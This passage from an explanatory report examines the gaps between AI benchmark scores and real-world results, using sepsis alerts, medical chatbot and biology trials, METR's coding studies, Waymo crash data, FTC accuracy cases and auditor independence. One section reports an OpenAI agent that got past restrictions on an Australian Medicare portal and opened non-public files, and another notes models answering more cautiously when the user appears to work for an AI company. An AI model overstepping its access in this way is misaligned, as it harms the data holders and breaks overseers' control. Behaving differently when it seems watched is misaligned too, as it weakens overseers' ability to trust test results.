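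| Health system | AUC | Encounters with sepsis | Risk score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 5.9% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 7.1% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 3.7% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 2.2% | 35 | 20% |

This time the developer's test scores predicted the results in use well. The AUC at the worst site was within 0.01 of Epic's range, and the AUCs at the two best sites were above it. The second version also did better than the first at all four sites, where the first had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84.

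The favourable findings apply only to hospitals that tune the model, because all four sites had tuned it. They also don't apply to the first version, which more than 100 organisations were still using in August 2025.

Even a high AUC leaves staff with many false alarms. At these thresholds, between 74% and 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients. Staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would occur in the next 12 hours. The thresholds also don't transfer between sites. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would have caught fewer with MetroHealth's threshold of 35.

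Two features of the study may have inflated the model's results. The study excluded patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because the model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The model was also sending alerts throughout the study, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and laboratory cultures. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from those orders, so some patients may have been counted as sepsis cases because of an alert that was then credited as a correct prediction. This effect was probably small, because sepsis rates stayed at their earlier levels and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the model's first version.

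Running a new product silently at first can avoid this problem. The invoice screener could record its verdicts for a month while the clerks, who can't see them, work as before. This would show how the screener handles the client's own invoices before any verdict affects a payment. But it wouldn't show whether clerks would make better decisions if they saw the verdicts, just as the sepsis study did not measure whether fewer patients died.

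### A medical chatbot with and without a user

Researchers have to test a system with people to find out whether it helps them. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten descriptions of everyday medical problems and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each patient might have.

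The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites. Participants read a description as though the symptoms were their own, chose how to respond and named the conditions they had considered.

When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

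In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because the user had left out something important. Of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information. The models suggested an average of about 2.2 conditions per conversation, only a third of which were correct, and many participants failed to pick out the correct suggestion. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

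Two tests without human participants would not have predicted these failures. In the first, the researchers gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions, taken from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching problem right. In the second, a language model played the patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and found different problems hard. Agent benchmarks in which a model plays the customer, like the business tasks that Li, Ko and colleagues ran 20 times each, may also fail to predict results with real people.

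The scoring may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed was relevant, and participants listed only 1.3 conditions on average. If the models listed more when they worked alone, they had more chances to be right. The models also received a complete description written by doctors, which real patients can't provide. But that objection applies equally to a vendor's benchmark score offered as evidence that a chatbot can advise the public.

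The trial took place between August and October 2024, so the models it tested are old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether people using them would do any better. A model that asked better questions might recover much of the missing information, but it would take a trial to show this because exam scores don't measure it. The participants also weren't ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them more carefully or panic.

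### Nine successes among 153 beginners

Readers can easily mistake a trial that finds no clear difference for proof that there is none. Leading language models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, which has raised fears that they could help beginners do dangerous laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a physical laboratory with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

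The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no technical instruction. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have access only to the internet. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who was in which group. The main measure, which the researchers registered before the trial, was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

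The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of beginners succeed without a model, that interval corresponds to success rates of about 1.6% to 17% with one. The trial therefore can't distinguish a model that makes beginners much less successful from one that more than doubles their success rate. The interval is wide because only nine people succeeded. If two more people in the group with language models had succeeded, the ratio would have been about 1.2, and the models would have appeared to help.

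When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the sequence with the internet alone and 40.4% with language models. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given a 90% chance of detecting the difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. At the observed success rate, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

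Some other results favoured the models. On a task that involved growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with language models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. A statistical model that combined all five tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after they saw how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

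Together, the results suggest that these models gave these beginners modest help or none, and that help of more than about 2.6-fold is unlikely. A developer can't use the main result to claim that its model gives beginners no help. The result also doesn't cover models released since the trial, or people with more practice using AI models.

The trial does show that benchmark scores were a poor guide to how much the models would help. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while beginners may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one task. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, perhaps because a video can show a hand movement that is hard to describe in text. People who used the models more did not do better on the cell-growing task.

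### Code that passes its tests

Researchers can apply expert review to outputs they already have, so it doesn't need a trial of this length. SWE-bench Verified grades repairs with automatic tests, but in a real open-source project a *maintainer* reads the code and decides whether to merge it, or add it to the project. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 repairs written by five AI models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

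To measure how often the maintainers would reject acceptable code, METR also gave them 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already merged, without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers accepted 68%. METR therefore divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores from maintainers averaged 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the automatic tests. Maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed. In some, the only problem was untidy code or a failure to follow the project's conventions, but others broke something else or didn't fix the reported bug. A model that scores 60% on the automatic tests is therefore likely to resolve fewer than 60% of a buyer's bugs.

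The adjustment assumes that maintainers judge good AI-written code as strictly as good human-written code. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human repairs, which would have raised the 68%. They worked without the automatic checks they normally use, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made things easier for the models.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any repair that failed the automatic tests. It checked a small sample and found that the tests rejected valid code on one of 27 tasks. OpenAI found many more overly strict tests when it audited the tasks its model o3 tended to fail, so on harder tasks the automatic score may be too low as well as too high.

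Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable code. Better prompts might have prevented many of the complaints about style. METR also found weak evidence that maintainers' scores were rising more slowly than benchmark scores, but this evidence largely disappeared when METR included only models that had been the best available at release.

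### Timing programmers with and without AI

Even code that a maintainer accepts may not have saved anyone time. In the METR study *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured whether AI saved time for 16 experienced programmers working on projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip then decided for almost every task whether they could use AI. The study fixed the list before the coin flips because AI can inflate other measures of output, such as lines of code, without getting more work done.

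The programmers predicted that AI would reduce their time per task by 24%. Experts in economics predicted a reduction of 39%, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%, yet the programmers believed afterwards that AI had reduced their time by 20%. Customers' reports that a product saves them time are therefore weak evidence unless somebody has timed the work.

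Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of the contributing factors were specific to this setting, where programmers worked on large, mature projects they knew well. The researchers warned that the result didn't show that AI was useless elsewhere or rule out a speedup from later models.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The returning programmers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the estimates unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One programmer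 finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others from joining.

The missing tasks were likely to be those on which AI saves the most time, so METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates. Programmers also found it hard to record their hours when they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) nevertheless states that the new data suggest recent models speed programmers up materially, then explains why the method has become unreliable. The claim may well be true, but it rests more on METR's conversations with programmers and its reasoning about the missing tasks than on the measurements.

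### Why the gaps recur

Most of the gaps in these studies arise because the cases, the users or the criteria of success differ between test and use. The new ImageNet photos were slightly harder than the originals. Members of the public and laboratory beginners asked worse questions than the people who write benchmarks, and maintainers required more of a repair than passing its tests.

Test conditions and conditions in use can also differ in several ways at once. Michigan's patients differed from those in Epic's data, and its researchers defined sepsis differently, so readers can't tell from the AUC of 0.63 alone how much each difference contributed. Applying Epic's definition to Michigan's patients would help separate the two effects. If the AUC rose to the level Epic had reported, the definition would explain most of the gap. If it stayed near 0.63, the patients or the hospital's record-keeping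 would be more likely causes.

Finding the cause matters because each cause has a different remedy. If clerks ignore the screener's correct warnings, a more accurate model won't help much, but a clearer display might. If the screener does badly on a new client's invoices, the vendor may be able to tune it, as the hospitals did with the sepsis model. If the vendor counts every flagged fraud as caught, but the client counts only those flagged before payment, they need to agree on a definition before anyone runs another test.

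METR's gap of 24 points can't justify a standard discount, such as halving every programming score, because it comes from five models, three projects and a single attempt at each task. Results in use can also be better than the test score. Two of the four health systems got a higher AUC than Epic had reported, and some participants in the medical trial noticed a chatbot's mistakes and redirected the conversation.

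### The limits of trials

A trial measures use more directly than a benchmark does, but it also relies on a linking assumption. The programmers in METR's first trial had worked on their projects for five years on average, so a company with new staff and a small program can't assume that its staff would be slowed down too. The laboratory trial supplied the equipment and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so it is a poor guide to what someone could do alone from start to finish. Researchers also can't ethically send people with real emergencies to a chatbot that may give them bad advice, which further limits the settings a trial can use.

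Trials also go out of date quickly. The medical trial appeared about 16 months after its last participant had finished, and its models were no longer the newest. None of these studies of language models included GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. A trial's findings about how people behave may stay accurate for longer than its percentages. For example, patients will probably go on leaving out symptoms whichever model they use, so a vendor with a newer model should show that the model copes when they do.

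These studies vary widely in the time and money they require. Participants in the laboratory trial attended an average of 37 four-hour sessions, or more than 22,000 hours of supervised laboratory time in total, and the main result was still inconclusive. METR's first trial took about 490 hours of programmers' work, or roughly $74,000 at $150 an hour. The medical trial paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in total. Doctors' time and the software cost extra, but a company that offers a chatbot to the public could afford such a trial for each major version.

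## Records from deployed systems and legal cases over accuracy claims

A deployed system keeps producing results after the money for a trial would have run out. A *field record* is a collection of those results. Because its cases come from real use, nobody has to assume that test cases resemble real ones. However, a customer who relies on last year's record still assumes that next year will be similar.

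To work out a failure rate from a field record, a vendor needs a count of failures, a count of uses, a definition of failure and a way to detect failures. Many published records consist only of a list of incidents. Suppose one vendor of invoice screeners lists 40 missed frauds for last year and a rival lists 10. The first vendor looks four times worse. But if its program screened 4 million invoices and the rival's screened 100,000, the first program missed one fraud per 100,000 invoices and the rival's missed ten. Without the number of invoices, a reader can't tell which program is better. (The number of *fraudulent* invoices would be more useful still, because a program can't miss a fraud that isn't there.)

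Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists seven large thefts of Australian customer data since 2022, including one that affected 9.5 million customers of the phone company Optus. The list shows that such thefts happen and how large they can be, but not how likely a company is to suffer one, because it leaves out the companies that didn't. Public databases of AI incidents have the same limitation. They also grow as more people use AI and more journalists write about it, even if the failure rate is falling.

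Undetected failures also distort a failure rate. Suppose clients report 15 frauds among 100,000 invoices that the screener approved. An investigator then rechecks 2,000 of the approved invoices, chosen at random, and finds six frauds. At that rate, the 100,000 invoices would include about 300 frauds, and clients would have noticed only about one in twenty. Because the estimate is based on only six frauds, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 110 to 650, but even 110 is far more than the 15 reported.

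### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, publishes an unusually complete field record. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It takes its crash counts from the reports that operators must file with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Waymo compares its rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. The crash counts in this table follow from the percentages and the numbers of avoided crashes that it publishes:

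| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes | Expected crashes with human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Three serious crashes is a small count, but chance can't explain a gap this large. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance, and even 8.8 would be 85% below the human figure. A bigger worry is how Waymo classifies crashes. It counts a crash as serious only if the police reported it as serious, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time. If three unknown crashes turned out to be serious, the count would double and the reduction would drop from 95% to 90%.

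Waymo's latest peer-reviewed paper on these comparisons, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covered 56.7 million miles. The paper found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. Waymo uses the same methods for its newer figures and publishes the data so others can check them, but the peer review did not cover the 215 million miles driven since.

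Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, including those who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. The comparison doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Waymo would like to measure that, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference. No public data exists for a comparison with taxi drivers.

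Waymo has to report even minor contact, whereas many people never report a crash to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. If it does so by dividing the police figure by 0.68, the unadjusted human rate is about 2.56 per million miles, and the reduction is still 74%, compared with 82% after the adjustment. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

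The correction for minor crashes would be much larger and less certain. Waymo's page puts the unreported share of crashes with only property damage at 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, which would mean multiplying the police figure by 2.5 or 3.3. A raw count of Waymo's crash reports would also be misleading, because 41% describe collisions that changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Waymo changed its website in June 2025 to focus on the most severe outcomes (Waymo, 2025). That is reasonable given these problems, but a company choosing its headline measure after seeing the data is always a reason for caution. Waymo still offers the figures for minor crashes as a download.

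Counting crashes instead of vehicles can also distort the comparison. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Waymo's rate counts each Waymo car in a crash, so the matching human figure is 3.3. Using 1.9 instead would make Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers look about 1.8 times as high as it is.

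Human drivers in San Francisco have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in Los Angeles is 0.86, which is 65% below the local human rate but would be 87% below San Francisco's. Waymo therefore uses local rates and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day because it lacks figures for human mileage by hour. The comparison also leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets much snow, so it provides little evidence about winter driving in a city like Minneapolis.

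The benefit also depends on the type of crash. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404, a reduction of 96%. For rear-end crashes, it had 88 where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of 48%.

Waymo pools the miles from all versions of its software and hardware. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles up to March, and its cars drove about 50 million more by the end of June. At the average rate, they would have about 0.6 serious crashes over that distance. If an update in April had tripled the crash rate, there would still have been a 19% chance of no serious crash by the end of June. The change would show up much sooner in crashes where an airbag deployed, because the expected number would rise from about 15 to 44. Waymo uses a safety case and separate tests, not this record, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

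Waymo includes deaths in the first row of the table but doesn't report them separately, because its cars haven't driven far enough for a meaningful comparison. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would average about three deaths over 271 million miles. Even a record of no deaths over that distance would not quite be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's death rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

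### A break-in that went unnoticed

Crashes are hard to miss. Many failures of AI systems leave no wreckage, and somebody has to search for them.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending got past restrictions on an Australian government website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It opened public and non-public files, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, when it reviewed earlier training and evaluation activity after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, on 10 September, 84 days after the break-in. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on OpenAI's account and press reports, adds that the email went to a public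 inbox and that the agency read it a day later. OpenAI has since said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

In July, OpenAI and the Australian government could both have truthfully said that they knew of no break-in at Medicare by an OpenAI agent. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect it. Cyprus Mail reports that OpenAI found "no evidence of patient records being accessed", and SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes a similar statement from Albanese. How reassuring these statements are depends on whether the logs would have shown such access.

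The incident also shows how a developer that searches hard for failures can end up with a worse record than one that doesn't. OpenAI's August review added a break-in to its record, which a company that never reread its old logs would have missed. A buyer comparing two vendors' incident counts should therefore ask what share of activity each vendor reviews, how soon it does so, and how often its reviewers catch failures planted as a test.

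If a vendor typically takes three months to discover and disclose an incident, the most recent three months of its record will always show too few incidents. An auditor can reduce this problem by judging a period that ended some time ago and checking how many incidents the vendor added to that period's record later.

Even if detection were perfect, this incident alone wouldn't give a failure rate, because the rate also depends on how many research tasks OpenAI's agents carried out that month. That number might have been in the thousands or the millions.

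### Claims that authorities have challenged

Buyers rarely see the evidence behind an advertised error rate, but authorities can demand it. Two cases brought by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, and one brought by the Texas attorney general show what authorities can find when they examine that evidence. The cases don't show how common unsupported claims are, because nobody has checked a random sample of AI vendors.

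All three cases were settled, and none of the companies admitted wrongdoing. The FTC issues a complaint when it has "reason to believe" that a company broke the law, and a complaint is not a court verdict. The "Findings" section in both FTC orders covers only the company's identity and the FTC's jurisdiction. The descriptions of the evidence below are therefore allegations unless stated otherwise.

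Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, Claude and other systems. It also claimed to have trained the tool on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway built the tool's model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on abstracts of research papers, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado did not itself test the tool on the marketing text that its customers typically submitted. It relied on the students' published result for academic text. In the same publication, the model's best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text was 74.5%, and it caught only 53.2% of the AI-written text.

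An FTC official somewhat overstated the model's inaccuracy when announcing the case, saying that the product "did no better than a coin toss". That is roughly true of its 53.2% accuracy on AI-written text, but not of its 74.5% overall accuracy. If both figures come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI-written texts, the model must have classified about 96% of the human texts correctly. It would then have mislabeled about 4% of human texts as AI-written, compared with half for a coin toss.

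Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of texts. With the same two rates, the model would be about 92% accurate if AI wrote only one text in ten, even though it would still miss almost half of those texts. A single accuracy figure for a detector therefore means little unless the vendor also reports the two error rates and the mix.

The final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well its tools detect AI-generated content unless it has adequate evidence. Workado must also tell its customers about the settlement, but it does not have to pay anything. Two civil society groups had asked for independent testing of the tool, but the FTC declined, saying the order already offered substantial protection.

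IntelliVision sold face recognition software for products such as home security systems. It claimed that the software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and "zero gender or racial bias", that it was trained on millions of faces, and that a photo or video could not fool it. The FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp*, compares these claims with tests by NIST, to which IntelliVision had submitted its software in 2019, 2022 and 2023. The published results showed that error rates differed by sex and region of birth. By December 2023, IntelliVision was not among the 100 best on one measure, how often the software fails to match two photos of the same person.

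According to the complaint, the training images also showed only about 100,000 people, and IntelliVision had used software to create several variants of each image. Ten altered photos of one person teach a program much less about the variety of human faces than photos of ten people, just as ten prompts from one template provide less evidence than ten independent prompts. The FTC accepted that IntelliVision had tested its protection against photos and videos, but considered the tests insufficient to support the claim that the system "cannot be fooled". A finite number of tests could not easily support such an absolute claim.

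Commissioner Andrew Ferguson supported the complaint but wrote separately about the word "bias". In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he points out that people disagree about whether an unbiased system must have equal error rates for every group. He didn't want the FTC to settle that question. He argued that because IntelliVision had left the word undefined, it needed evidence for every reasonable interpretation a customer might give it. The FTC announced the final order in January 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Settles IntelliVision Deceptive Facial Recognition Claims*, 2025). The order forbids IntelliVision from making claims about accuracy, bias or resistance to being fooled by photos and videos unless it has competent and reliable testing to support them.

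**Pieces Technologies** makes software that summarises patients' records for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is false or misleading output. At least four major Texas hospitals used its products. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate is per summary, up to 54 of those could contain a severe hallucination without contradicting the advertisement.

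To support such a rate by testing, Pieces would need about 300,000 summaries in a row without a severe error, by the rule of three. If a doctor took five minutes to check each summary against the patient's record, this would take 25,000 hours. If the rate applies to single statements rather than whole summaries, and each summary contains 50 statements, a rate of 1 per 100,000 would mean a severe error in about one summary in 2,000.

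Pieces had developed the metrics itself. The Texas Attorney General said in a press release that an investigation had "found" deceptive claims. The September 2024 settlement was worded more cautiously. According to *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, a post by the law firm Kelley Drye, the settlement described the error rate Pieces had claimed as "likely inaccurate" and alleged that the claims "may have violated" the state's consumer protection law. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes its rate is accurate. It also said the press release misrepresented the agreement. There is no public verdict on the true error rate.

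The agreement carries no civil penalties, according to the National Law Review. Pieces must either explain clearly in its advertising what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. The agreement lasts five years, and Texas can end it after one.

### What counts as "competent and reliable"

In the Workado order, the FTC defines *competent and reliable evidence* as tests, studies or other evidence based on the expertise of professionals in the relevant area. Qualified people must have carried out and evaluated the work objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate and reliable. The order requires scientific evidence when experts would expect it.

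The evidence must also be sufficient in quality, quantity and timeliness to show that the claim is true, "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence". A vendor therefore can't rely on one good result and ignore the bad ones, as the FTC accused Workado of doing. The vendor must have the evidence every time it makes the claim. If an update has substantially changed the product, the old test probably no longer qualifies.

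The order then lists the records that Workado must keep for any test it relies on. They correspond closely to the weaknesses of benchmark scores:

- the test protocol, any changes to it, and the reasons for the chosen methods and metrics;
- the test data, with its sources and the share of each type of case;
- the steps taken to keep training data out of the test;
- the reasons why the test data suits the product's expected use;
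- the statistical analysis, including *confusion matrices*, which are tables of right and wrong answers for each type of case.

The fourth item is a written linking assumption. The last item would expose an invoice screener that reaches 97% accuracy by approving everything. The order also requires Workado to keep any test or complaint that casts doubt on a claim. Under the same order, the vendor of the erratic screener could not advertise the best of ten benchmark runs and delete the other nine.

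The FTC adds requirements for IntelliVision that are suited to face recognition. The company has to record how many images it used, how many different people appear in them, how it altered the images, and any demographic information it collected. With those records, a reader could tell whether a test used images of a million people or a million altered images of 100,000 people.

These records are mainly for the FTC, not for customers. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) describes a requirement that Workado post a statement of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order has no section containing this requirement, although one of its definitions still refers to that section.

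The orders bind only the companies they name, but the ban on deceptive practices behind them also covers other vendors. In a 1984 policy statement, which Ferguson quotes, the FTC says it expects companies to have evidence in advance for any reasonable interpretation of their advertising. A customer of the invoice screener could reasonably take "97% accurate" to mean accuracy on the customer's own invoices. A vendor that tested only clean digital files would do better to advertise "97% accurate on clean digital invoices".

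The standard doesn't specify a number of trials, a confidence level or an acceptable gap between test and use. It depends on what experts generally accept, and AI testers still disagree about much of that. The law firm Crowell, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), describes the standard for AI performance claims as still under development and expects it to require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

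The FTC can set much more specific requirements when a field has settled methods. In a case against Nestlé over health drinks, the FTC required at least two well-designed human clinical studies before the company could claim that a drink reduced children's sick days. An equivalent rule for AI might require two independent tests on customers' own data, but the field has not yet agreed on such tests.

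Vague wording makes the standard harder to apply. JD Supra reports that Ferguson has complained that the FTC "appears to have articulated at least three inconsistent standards" for claims that begin with "up to". In 1983 the FTC accepted such a claim if an appreciable number of customers could achieve the maximum. In 2012 it told window companies they needed evidence that all or almost all customers could achieve it. A screener that reaches 98% accuracy for one client in five and 85% for the rest might pass as "up to 98% accurate" under the first rule but would fail under the second.

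## Who tested the system and under what rules

In the IntelliVision case, the FTC could compare the company's advertising with NIST's published results. Buyers of AI systems rarely have independent results like these. Usually the developer ran the tests itself, or chose and paid the testers, and then decided what to publish.

### Four kinds of tester

A developer's own staff know the system best, and they can switch off its safeguards, read its training records and repeat a test a thousand times. But they also work for a company that wants to release the product. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a release early to meet a deadline. A favourable in-house result therefore needs more support than an unfavourable one, because the developer had an interest in finding it. For example, Anthropic had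 little reason to invent a fault when it reported that an early version of Claude Opus 5 had double-counted an expense.

Outside testers paid by the developer bring new expertise and have less stake in the launch, but they may want to be hired again. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they "have to be careful" so that companies will let them back in. Earlier work for the same client can also be a problem, for example if the firm helped design the safeguards it is now testing.

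Researchers who have no contract with the developer can publish what they like, but most have only an ordinary user's access. They usually can't switch off the filters, find out which version of the model they are testing, or test versions that the developer uses only internally. If they report no problems, that is therefore weaker evidence than the same finding from testers with fuller access.

Government testers don't need the developer's money, and some can use secret intelligence about threats. The UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found problems before release that developers then fixed. But developers take part voluntarily and keep a lot of influence over the terms. Governments also publish little about their tests. AISI publishes more than most, but its results for Claude Opus 5 appeared in Anthropic's system card.

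The tester's identity can affect how a model behaves. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko reports an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI company. If the same happens in safety tests, a developer's staff could get better results than a customer would from identical questions.

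### Scope, timing and publication

Outside testers who receive confidential information from a developer usually work under a private contract negotiated for that one project. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the scope and timing of these assessments and what the testers publish.

A developer has many systems besides its best-known product, such as cheaper models, internal tools and special versions for large customers. If it gives testers only the best-behaved one, their report can be accurate and still mislead readers about the rest. Brundage and colleagues call this *portfolio blindness*. For example, the vendor of the invoice screener might submit its standard edition for testing while its biggest clients use a custom edition with looser settings.

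Developers often change a system without giving outside testers early access, or give them access only after customers are using the new version. Testers who get a system a few days before launch can do little more than run tests they prepared earlier, and the developer has little time to fix what they find.

A vendor that controls which reports are published can make even an honest auditor's report weak evidence. Suppose each auditor has an 80% chance of finding the fault in a faulty screener and a 10% chance of wrongly reporting one in a sound screener. If the vendor hires one auditor and must publish the result, a clean report multiplies the odds that the screener is sound by 4.5 (0.9 divided by 0.2). Now suppose the vendor hires five auditors, whose errors are independent, and publishes one clean report if it gets any. It will almost always get one if the screener is sound, but it will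 also get one 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵) if the screener is faulty, so the published report multiplies the odds by only about 1.5.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have access comparable to that of its own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. The company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

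Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that any right to redact defeats the purpose. He also worries that evaluators with a desk and a badge will make friends with the staff and then find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, a law professor who directs a consultancy, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also argues that auditors mainly need access to people, because they can't find their way through a million documents alone. Some closeness is therefore hard to avoid. More than 200 researchers and evaluators have signed a letter suggesting that several evaluation groups get the same access as the company's own safety staff and keep full editorial control. This could partly remedy the problem, because a group that had become too friendly would risk being contradicted by another.

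### Four levels of assurance

An *assurance level* is a stated degree of confidence that an audit's depth and access can justify. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose systems. Each level replaces some of the trust in the developer with direct checks:

| Level | Auditors' access | What they still take on trust | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
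|---|---|---|---|
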